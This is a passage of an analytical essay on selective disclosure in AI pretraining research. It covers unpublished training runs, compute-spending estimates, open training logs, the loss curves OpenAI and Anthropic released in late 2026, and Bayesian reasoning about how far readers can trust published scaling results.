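The choice of text for measuring loss could also change which training data looked better. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a question-answering test, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better with loss measured on code.

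Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tests that appear in two separate studies, and found that three of them showed different trends in each. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The two teams had used different model designs and formatted the questions differently, and one had offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This is the same range-of-sizes problem, but no company was involved.

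These irregular results come from openly available research, so they are not evidence of concealment, but they roughly indicate how a company's test scores should look if it published them without selection. If a company ran all 46 tests and published five at random, the chance that all five would show clean curves would be about 1 in 160. The 39 percent share of clean curves comes from one set of models and tests, and a company's share could be higher, since careful tuning and larger test sets both reduce noise. Still, a paper is more likely to have left out some tests if it shows several test scores all rising smoothly with scale than if it shows smooth loss curves, because loss usually does fall smoothly.

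## How many training runs go unpublished, and what they contain

Outsiders don't know how many training runs a company made beyond the ones it plotted, but they can use financial documents to set rough limits on what those extra runs cost. A few open projects have published detailed records of their failures.

### Four kinds of hidden run

Most unpublished runs are probably small tests of settings and designs. A researcher trains a small model with a new learning rate or data mixture, compares it with the old recipe, and keeps whichever did better. In 2019, Emma Strubell and colleagues described a university project of this kind, in which researchers ran 4,789 training jobs over six months to develop one published model.

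Such tests can take very little of a large company's compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ operations, so a tenth of the compute for a 10²⁶-operation run would be enough for 10,000 tests of that size.

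A small test usually gives little evidence about whether scaling works, because it compares two recipes at one size. The exception is a recipe that does better than another at small sizes but worse at large ones, which nobody can identify from the small test alone.

The runs in a scaling ladder show directly where the scaling curve bends. They can also be very cheap. The runs behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast were so small that ten of them would cost at most 1 percent as much as GPT-4. A company could hide a whole ladder, including the one run that spoiled the fit, without any visible effect on its accounts.

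Other large runs failed for engineering reasons. BigScience, the international collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, first tried to train models with 104 billion parameters, but the training diverged beyond repair. The team suspected its 16-bit number format and switched to one that can represent a wider range of values. The final model, with 176 billion parameters, then trained successfully. The failure shows that large runs are hard to carry out, but it gives almost no information about the loss a successful run would reach. Investors need to consider both the difficulty and the achievable loss when estimating what the next model will cost.

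Large completed runs are the strongest evidence against a scaling claim when their loss was worse than forecast. A model can match its forecast loss and still disappoint its developers because its test scores barely improved or because it costs too much to run for customers. In that case the scaling law held, and the company was wrong about the benefits of lower loss.

### What the spending figures imply

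Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents shown to investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, excluding the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run.

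The final runs came to about $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's share at 9.6 percent and repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. MiniMax spent 22.6 percent on final runs and Z.ai 12.3 percent. If $s$ is that share, the ratio of other R&D spending to spending on final runs is

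$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

For every dollar OpenAI spent on the final run of a released model, it spent about $9.40 (0.904 divided by 0.096) on other computing that outsiders mostly never hear about. The same ratio is 7.1 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax.

The ratio of hidden to published training compute is probably lower than 9.4, because part of the remaining money paid for other work, such as generating synthetic data. Experiments also lose more hardware time than final runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar buys fewer operations. Nobody has published figures for either effect. If half of the remaining money went to training runs, and those runs got half as many operations per dollar, the ratio would fall from 9.4 to about 2.4.

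The estimate for final runs is also uncertain, and it depends mostly on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch assumed that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. The upper ends give nearly $1.2 billion, which would raise the final runs' share to about a quarter and lower the ratio to about 3.

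Calling a run "published" because its model was released also overstates how much was disclosed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 but did not say how much compute it took, so even for this run, only the product was public. In 2024, runs without disclosed loss and compute would have outnumbered runs with both by far more than 9 to 1.

The figures set an upper limit on the number of large failed runs. If OpenAI had spent all of its remaining $4.5 billion on runs the size of GPT-4.5, at $390 million each, it could have paid for about 11. The true number must be much smaller, because the same money also paid for every small test, but the accounts are consistent with none, two or five.

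These figures are also getting old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total. The way a company divides its budget could change a lot as its spending grows that much.

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Many readers took the $5.6 million for the cost of developing the model. If DeepSeek's ratio of total R&D compute to final-run compute were between MiniMax's and OpenAI's, its total R&D compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million, but DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to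 calculate that ratio.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its budget, though not the split that matters here. Epoch AI puts its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that expense went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

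In September 2026, Anthropic also proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs report how they allocate compute. Its snapshot of its own allocation covered one week in July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent. Either category could include both small tests and large runs, so these percentages do not separate final runs from experiments.

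A rough bound is still possible. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing by the chip's useful speed and multiplying by its hourly price. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million on a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour. More than half of $8.9 billion, or at least $4.5 billion, would pay for about 20 runs of that size in six months.

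So final runs probably took a minority of Anthropic's R&D compute as well. The bound would fail if one or two of its largest models took many times more than 10²⁶ operations, which is possible because the statement covers only "most" models. Anthropic also relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips, whose prices differ from those in the formula.

### Projects that kept a record

The best-known public log of a large training run is the set of notes Meta's engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model. Meta published the notes when it released the model in May 2022. They describe earlier attempts with other settings, which the team abandoned because training kept becoming unstable, and then a final run that needed constant attention.

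Meta's paper reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic ones. The team replaced over 100 machines. The loss also diverged several times, and the engineers usually recovered by returning to a saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate. The team estimated that the run would have taken about 33 days on 1,024 chips without interruptions, so interruptions and other slowdowns took up nearly half of the two months.

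A company that published only the final loss would hide the hardware faults and learning rate changes that occurred during the run. The hardware faults have no bearing on the scaling curve, but the learning rate changes are a harder case because the engineers made them by hand after seeing the loss, so nobody could repeat the run from a short list of its settings.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours, and attributes roughly 78 percent of them to hardware. Even so, more than 90 percent of the time went to useful training. Counting these interruptions as failed runs would greatly overstate the failure rate, because nearly all of them delayed training by only a few minutes or hours.

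Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, tries to make every experiment it runs public. Before starting an experiment, a researcher opens a GitHub page stating what it is meant to test, and the code and results are then public. This is similar to the registries that Scargle recommended, and it would prevent most of the six ways of dropping a result if the researchers register every experiment.

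Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, from 2025, is the clearest example of why the record is useful. The team started with a design that had worked for its 8-billion-parameter model, but partway through training the loss began to spike. Rebuilding the optimiser's internal state didn't solve the problem, and neither did switching to a different optimiser. The team then added a step that rescales some of the numbers inside the model's attention layers, and training continued normally. A company could have described the final design accurately without mentioning that the earlier one had stopped working somewhere between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

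Marin also produced Delphi, the scaling study that tested its own extrapolation on seven larger runs. Someone who suspects an eighth large run went badly can look for it in the project's public record. But Marin works at a much smaller scale than the leading companies. Its 32-billion-parameter model took on the order of 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the 10²⁶ mentioned above.

The share of large training runs that fail at the leading companies is unknown. In the three open records described here, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, every team abandoned at least one configuration at large scale before finding one that worked. This counts projects that ran into trouble, not individual runs, and all three projects eventually finished. A team that spent its whole budget without producing a usable model would have had less reason to publish a log, so even the open records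 may be subject to publication bias.

Some open projects also reported the resources they used outside the final run, which allows a comparison with the companies. The OPT paper estimates that ablations, baselines and downtime roughly doubled the total cost. A study of BLOOM's carbon footprint found that the final run used about 37 percent of the project's computing energy. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit behind the OLMo models, reported in 2025 that developing a series of models had about half the environmental impact of training them.

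| Project or company | Measured in | Other work per unit of final training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo series | Environmental impact | about 0.5 |
| OPT-175B | Cost | about 1 |
| BLOOM | Energy | about 1.7 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 7.1 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.4 |

The open projects' ratios are much lower, and secrecy is probably not the main reason. A project that builds one family of models counts only the work on that family, while OpenAI's budget also covers basic research and products that were never released. Followers can also save money by copying what works. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai does not.

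A high ratio of unpublished to published compute does not by itself mean that the published record is biased. OpenAI's ratio of 9.4 would be harmless if the company reported every large run and every run in its scaling ladder. The record could be very misleading even at a ratio of 0.5, if the unpublished third of the compute included the one large run that fell short of its predicted performance.

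### Reports of failed pretraining at OpenAI

Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe large training runs at OpenAI that finished, or nearly finished, with disappointing results. The reports rely mostly on anonymous staff, and OpenAI has not confirmed the details.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting months, and that each run hit new problems and fell short of researchers' hopes. It put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the model was widely seen as disappointing.

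The Information reported in August 2025 that Orion had trouble partly because changes that worked on smaller models stopped working as it grew. If true, this is the kind of hidden result that matters most. Later that year, The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a new model partly to fix bugs in its pretraining process. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry analysis firm, claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. That claim is compatible with the release of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew from its developer service within months.

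None of these reports gives a loss figure, so readers can't tell whether Orion missed its scaling curve or matched it but proved less useful than hoped. OpenAI's staff, however, gave a more positive account. In a recorded conversation in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team told chief executive Sam Altman that the model had met its goal of being ten times smarter than GPT-4. They also described a long struggle with unexpected problems, including a bug that caused occasional crashes until they traced it to a standard function for adding numbers. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI has since published its loss trend going back to GPT-3.5, which is better evidence on those years than anonymous accounts of morale.

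Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. This seemed to support the pessimists, but a company can stop scaling up without having seen scaling fail. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to tie up around half of them for three months to follow the old trend. It also needed those chips for customers and experiments. Meanwhile, training models to reason after pretraining gave comparable gains for much less money. So the missing giant run may never have existed. Dye's model of disclosure allows for this possibility, which an outsider who treats every silence as a failure would overlook.

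Anthropic announced a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for 2024 but never released it, and reporters disagreed about whether the training run had gone badly. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the model did better than its predecessor on tests, but by less than it should have given its size and cost. A month later, SemiAnalysis reported that the model had scaled as expected and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to help train a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger model was involved in training Sonnet. His statement contradicts SemiAnalysis on how Anthropic used the model, but leaves open whether it had scaled as expected.

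## What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed in late 2026

Anonymous accounts of disappointing training runs at OpenAI did not include loss figures. OpenAI published its own figures for those years on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. These releases are the closest thing yet to a test of selective disclosure in scaling research, because outsiders can compare the two companies' previously private results with OpenAI's public statements at the time.

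### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki reported the base-model loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored them on the same code, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Nobody outside the company has that code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) collects the main values. They are averages of natural logarithms, as Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains, so each one converts into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the actual next token.

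| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

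Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hesitated to publish because publishing helps competitors, but that the urgency of shared safety measures now outweighs that concern. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

### How sharply the curve turned

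Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the figures. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then, and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes a point on OpenAI's chart for an internal model.

A standard scaling law predicts that the loss curve will flatten if compute grows steadily. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining distance to the loss floor. If GPT-4's loss were 0.40 above the floor, the next three tenfold increases would lower it by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. A curve that steepens needs some other cause, such as a jump in compute, a better recipe, different training data or a measurement error.

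The sevenfold figure is less certain than the bend itself, because the fit has to estimate a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend from about a dozen points. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's range is fourfold to tenfold, depending on how it fits the trend.

The early slope also depends heavily on one model. At 0.022 a year, the total change over the three to four years before the bend is between 0.07 and 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. A series that started at GPT-4 would have an early slope close to zero, so the ratio of the two slopes would be very large and nearly meaningless.

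Forecasts depend heavily on which slope is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, would take about five months at the recent pace and about three years at the old one.

### Nearly three flat years

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's loss barely changed. Mowshowitz sees little difference between the two models and says the improvement began with GPT-5.3. The public learned of this plateau only in November 2026, about nine months after the loss had started falling again.

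The exception was GPT-4.5 (Orion), which Mowshowitz puts level with the much later GPT-5.5. The one model that OpenAI had made much bigger therefore did predict text better. This is some evidence that the scaling law still held, though a model's loss can be lower than its predecessor's and still higher than the company forecast.

Meanwhile, the models kept getting more capable. Epoch AI combines many test scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. In both analyses, it links the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so doesn't change the base model's loss.

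Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The two models were released 11 months apart, whereas a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years at the pace of the non-reasoning models.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall steeply, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index rose faster to match. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note, which Techkoll describes. A base model's loss measures how well it predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens on a question, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Models differ in how well they use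 those extra tokens, and improving that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes.

OpenAI's models have varied in their balance between prediction and the ability to use long answers. Gains in using long answers during 2024 and 2025, followed by gains in prediction during 2026, could add up to a fairly steady rise in test scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in its notes, which get less review than its reports.

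OpenAI did not mention the flat stretch in its public statements at the time. In November 2024, days after The Information's report on Orion, Altman posted "there is no wall" on X. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the new model as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". The announcement gave test scores as evidence, including 94.6 percent on a mathematics competition, 74.9 percent on a set of real software problems and 46.2 percent on the hardest part of a health test, but no loss figure.

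Test scores rose, so these statements were not false. Altman was right if the "wall" meant AI progress in general. His claim is harder to defend if it meant pretraining, because OpenAI had by then gone 20 months without releasing a base model that predicted the company's own code much better than GPT-4 did.

OpenAI's choice of measure is more suspicious. The company used test scores to demonstrate intelligence when loss was about where GPT-4 had left it, but when loss was falling fast, its chief scientist wrote that tracking progress on better compressors, meaning models with lower loss, is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". That fits the fourth of company X's options, choosing the metric that looks good. A more ordinary explanation for the GPT-5 announcement, though, is that customers care about what a model can do and have no use for its loss.

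### Doubts about the curve

Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer ones. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.90 nats per token. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 nats per token.

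If OpenAI did not correct for the tokenizer change, the newer models would look worse than they were, hiding some of the progress after GPT-4. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Reporting loss per character would avoid the problem.

The test data is another weakness. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. According to overfeed.news, the company also calls it the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that it has used others. Outsiders cannot see whether the curve has the same shape on those datasets.

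The philosopher Toby Ord raised the most specific worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measuring loss on code. Developers have trained recent models with more focus on code. A company that put twice as much code into its training data would see its loss on code fall, even if the model got no better at predicting anything else. Raschka, who does not doubt the progress, also lists the share of code in the training mix as a possible source of the next gains.

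Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on models that anyone can download. The method was as follows:

1. Take 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters.
2. Measure the loss of each base model on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous data), all written after the models' training data ended.
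3. Adjust the losses so that they do not depend on the tokenizer.
4. Fit a formula that predicts each model's ECI score from its loss and its release date, and see whether the choice of text changes the answer.

Losses on the three mixes rose and fell together, and the choice of mix hardly changed the headline result. That makes Ord's worry less pressing, and Mowshowitz also doubts that the curve is an artefact. But losses on single datasets agreed less closely than losses on the mixes, and OpenAI used one dataset from one codebase. Open models also don't show how far OpenAI changed its own training mix.

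gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but objects to how METR presented them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before that. The company then fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power that it had not yet been able to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave time for another large run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

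If gw is right, the steep slope is a one-time catch-up and will not last. This would also mean the failures were real and the press reports about OpenAI's pretraining trouble were broadly correct.

### What the chart leaves out

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so readers can see when loss fell but not how much compute that took. Raschka takes the chart as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures against a scaling law.

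A fall from 0.91 to 0.79, roughly what METR's steep slope gives for the nine months after the bend, can help show how much is missing. This example assumes that OpenAI's recipe stayed the same and that the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants applies to its code.

| Assumed floor | Distance above the floor, before and after | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.49 | about 4 times |
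| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.29 | about 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.19 | about 26 times |

If OpenAI had used four times as much compute, the fall could be due to ordinary scaling, a large improvement in method, or a mixture of the two, depending on a floor that outsiders do not know. Compute figures for all 13 models would let outsiders at least begin to estimate that floor.

The chart also gives little information about failed runs, because every point except the internal model is a model that OpenAI released, and a run that went badly usually does not become a product. A flat line on such a chart could mean that a company trained nothing larger, that it tried, failed, and kept selling models of the old quality, or that it used one base model several times. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as they would if o3 were GPT-4o's base model with more reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal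 reported at least two large runs for Orion, and GPT-4.5 was the only model released from them.

OpenAI has not published the loss it expected from these runs either, except for GPT-4. Comparing the forecasts with the results would show whether the scaling law failed between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.5 could have beaten GPT-4 by a wide margin and still had a higher loss than the scaling law predicted.

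### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, noting that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading labs to publish theirs.

Techkoll reports that METR looked at the new curve and thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

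The two companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can tell from the numbers whose models predict text better. Kaplan's article has a separate chart for each. In earlier research, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.9 on DeepMind's test text and GPT-3.5's was 0.99 on OpenAI's code, but this doesn't mean GPT-3.5 was twice as good, because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose. Even comparing slopes is rough, since a fall of 0.1 may be harder to achieve on one text than on another. Mowshowitz thinks this matters little at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes across one company's models.

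Anthropic may have shown its figures to others before it published them. METR had examined the company's models for a report that Anthropic released with redactions. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version includes the loss scores. A company can choose who sees its results as well as which results to publish, so an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may know about a plateau that the public does not.

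Kaplan mainly argues that loss is a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss, so a lab that respected a cap on loss could still make its models far more capable. Among the open models Ivanov studied, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress (52 percent, confidence interval 35 to 75) continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

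Capability trends are no better for dating progress in pretraining. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a comment thread (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that the 2024 speed-up in the ECI came from OpenAI's models alone. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. One explanation is that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. A reader who saw only the test scores would have placed a large pretraining gain at OpenAI in the middle of the period when its loss improved least.

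Ivanov also raises the possibility that labs could get around a limit by making their losses artificially high. In his extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, yet it can be as capable as any other. Companies usually prefer to publish a low loss to impress investors, but one close to a legal or voluntary cap would prefer a high loss. If limits are based on loss, readers will have to watch for bias in both directions.

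### Selective timing or ordinary secrecy

The case for selective timing starts with the dates. OpenAI has publicly shown its pretraining loss twice. In March 2023 it showed that its forecast for GPT-4 had come true, and in November 2026 it showed a steep fall. It published nothing similar in between, when the news was dull. The November 2026 release resembles the hypothetical example of Company X, which held back a run that had missed its predicted curve until it could publish the repair alongside it. The flat period now helps OpenAI too, because it makes the later fall look more dramatic.

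That coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 44 months between the GPT-4 report and Pachocki's post, about nine came after the turn, so a release date picked at random would have had about a one in five chance of falling in the good period. OpenAI's stated reason, concern that AI was improving too fast, would also explain the late date, because the steep fall in loss would have prompted the release even if nobody had cared how the chart looked. The post also came less than two months after the White House Accord, in which the labs agreed to develop common safety standards, and Altman linked the two.

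Two other facts favor ordinary secrecy over selective disclosure as the explanation. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5's loss private in February 2025, although it was clearly better than GPT-4's and the press was widely reporting that the model had disappointed. A company that published good losses and hid bad ones would have had good reason to release that figure, unless it fell short of the forecast. Anthropic provides clearer evidence, because its loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was flat, and it still published no curve until December 2026.

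Both companies evidently thought even their loss figures were worth hiding, whereas disclosure theory seemed to predict that companies would publish the good ones, because a number alone reveals so little about technique. Their secrecy fits Pachocki's worry about showing competitors where OpenAI stood, since a rival that learns how well a company's base models predict text can tell whether its own methods are ahead or behind.

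On balance, the evidence points to a general habit of secrecy that OpenAI found easier to break once the news was good. That habit alone explains most of what outsiders missed. The weaker claim about timing is hard to rule out, because OpenAI would have faced awkward questions if it had published the same chart in December 2025, when it would have shown GPT-5.2 level with a model from early 2023. Only OpenAI's staff could know whether the company would have published it then for the sake of safety.

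Selective disclosure harmed readers whatever the motive. Throughout 2024 and 2025, investors, forecasters and officials argued about whether pretraining had stalled, while OpenAI kept the most relevant measurements unpublished. People who believed the anonymous reports had a more accurate view of OpenAI's loss than people who took rising test scores as a sign that pretraining was going well. But anyone who concluded that pretraining had reached its limit was also wrong, as the fall in loss in 2026 showed.

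Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed to publishing the loss of every new base model when it is finished. Such a commitment would prevent them from choosing when to disclose those losses. If OpenAI's curve flattens again, the date the public learns of it will be better evidence of the company's motives than anything in the November post.

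## How far an outsider should discount published scaling results

An outsider can decide how much to believe a published scaling curve without knowing the company's motives. They can estimate how likely the company would have been to publish the same curve if its trend were about to fail, then use Bayes' rule to turn that estimate into a degree of belief.

For example, an undecided reader might give a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that a company's scaling trend will hold for the next tenfold increase in compute. The company trains a run ladder, a series of models of increasing size. The ladder looks clean if every run lands close to the fitted curve. If the hypothesis is true, this happens with probability 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still 0.3, because the runs may be too small to show the trend bending.

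### One ladder and the best of five

Suppose the company trains one ladder, gets a clean result and publishes it. The reader's belief becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

If a company ran only one scaling ladder and it came out clean, a reader should draw the same conclusion from the published result whether or not the company would have withheld an unclean one. Under either policy, the reader sees a clean ladder with probability 0.9 if the trend holds and 0.3 if it doesn't.

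Now suppose the company trains five independent ladders and publishes one clean one if it gets any. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the published result is if the hypothesis is true, was 3 for a single ladder. For the best of five it is

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^5}{1 - 0.7^5} = \frac{0.99999}{0.83193} \approx 1.2$$

A clean scaling ladder raises an outsider's belief that the trend holds to only 0.55, because a company with a failing trend would still get at least one clean ladder 83 percent of the time.

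The four unpublished ladders could greatly change a reader's estimate. A reader who saw all five would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.92 if four were clean, but would put the odds at about 800 to 1 against it if only one was. Someone who sees only the published ladder cannot tell these cases apart.

In practice the reader doesn't know how many attempts the company made. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models this with a sender who can run a random number of extra experiments and a receiver who sees neither that number nor the undisclosed results. In the ladder example, a reader who thinks one attempt and five attempts equally likely ends up at 0.63. This is slightly below 0.65, the midpoint between 0.75 for one attempt and 0.55 for five, because seeing a clean ladder raises the probability of five attempts from 50 to 60 percent. If the company would have kept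 training ladders until one came out clean, the published ladder is no evidence and the reader's belief stays at 0.5.

*Time to adjust* (2020), which concerns experimental psychology, separates selection that readers can see, such as a headline result drawn from twenty reported comparisons, from selection they cannot. Readers can correct for the visible kind by allowing for the number of comparisons. In a scaling paper, the choice of fit is visible if the paper shows fits with and without a floor, but hidden if it shows only the better-looking fit, even if it includes every run.

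Correlation between attempts reduces the discount for unpublished failures. Five ladders built by one team with the same code and data will tend to succeed or fail together. If there is an even chance that all five share a single outcome, and they are otherwise independent, belief after one clean ladder is published is 0.63 instead of 0.55. If the five are perfectly correlated, they amount to one attempt, and belief returns to 0.75. But correlation also makes several published successes weaker evidence. Five independent clean ladders, all published, would raise belief above 0.99, while five perfectly correlated ones would leave it at 0.75.

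Repeating the same scaling ladder gives nearly the same losses, so repeats add almost nothing to the effective number of attempts. Trying five recipes or five test sets adds much more.

A company can also hide results while publishing some of its unfavorable ones. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the best strategy for whoever discloses the data is roughly to claim a somewhat inflated result and then release a large body of evidence with the scatter a reader would expect if the claim were true. Suppose a company has compared a new recipe with an old one 100 times and the new one won 50. It could publish all 50 wins and 21 of the losses, and report that the recipe wins 70 percent of the time. The record would look honest because it includes many losses, and a reader would need to know that the company ran 100 comparisons to detect the omission. A larger exaggeration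 would be harder to hide. To claim 90 percent, the company could publish only five or six losses, and a reader might wonder why the sample was so small.

### What silence is worth

Readers should sometimes change their minds when a company publishes nothing about a scaling ladder, too. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a "selection-naive" reader, who weighs the published evidence carefully but draws no conclusion from missing results. A correct Bayesian reader considers how probable the silence was under each hypothesis, which depends on the company's disclosure policy.

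| Policy for a single ladder | Chance of silence if the trend holds | Chance of silence if it fails | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every clean result, hide the rest | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Publish half of the clean results, hide the rest | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Even chance of the policy above or of publishing nothing | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
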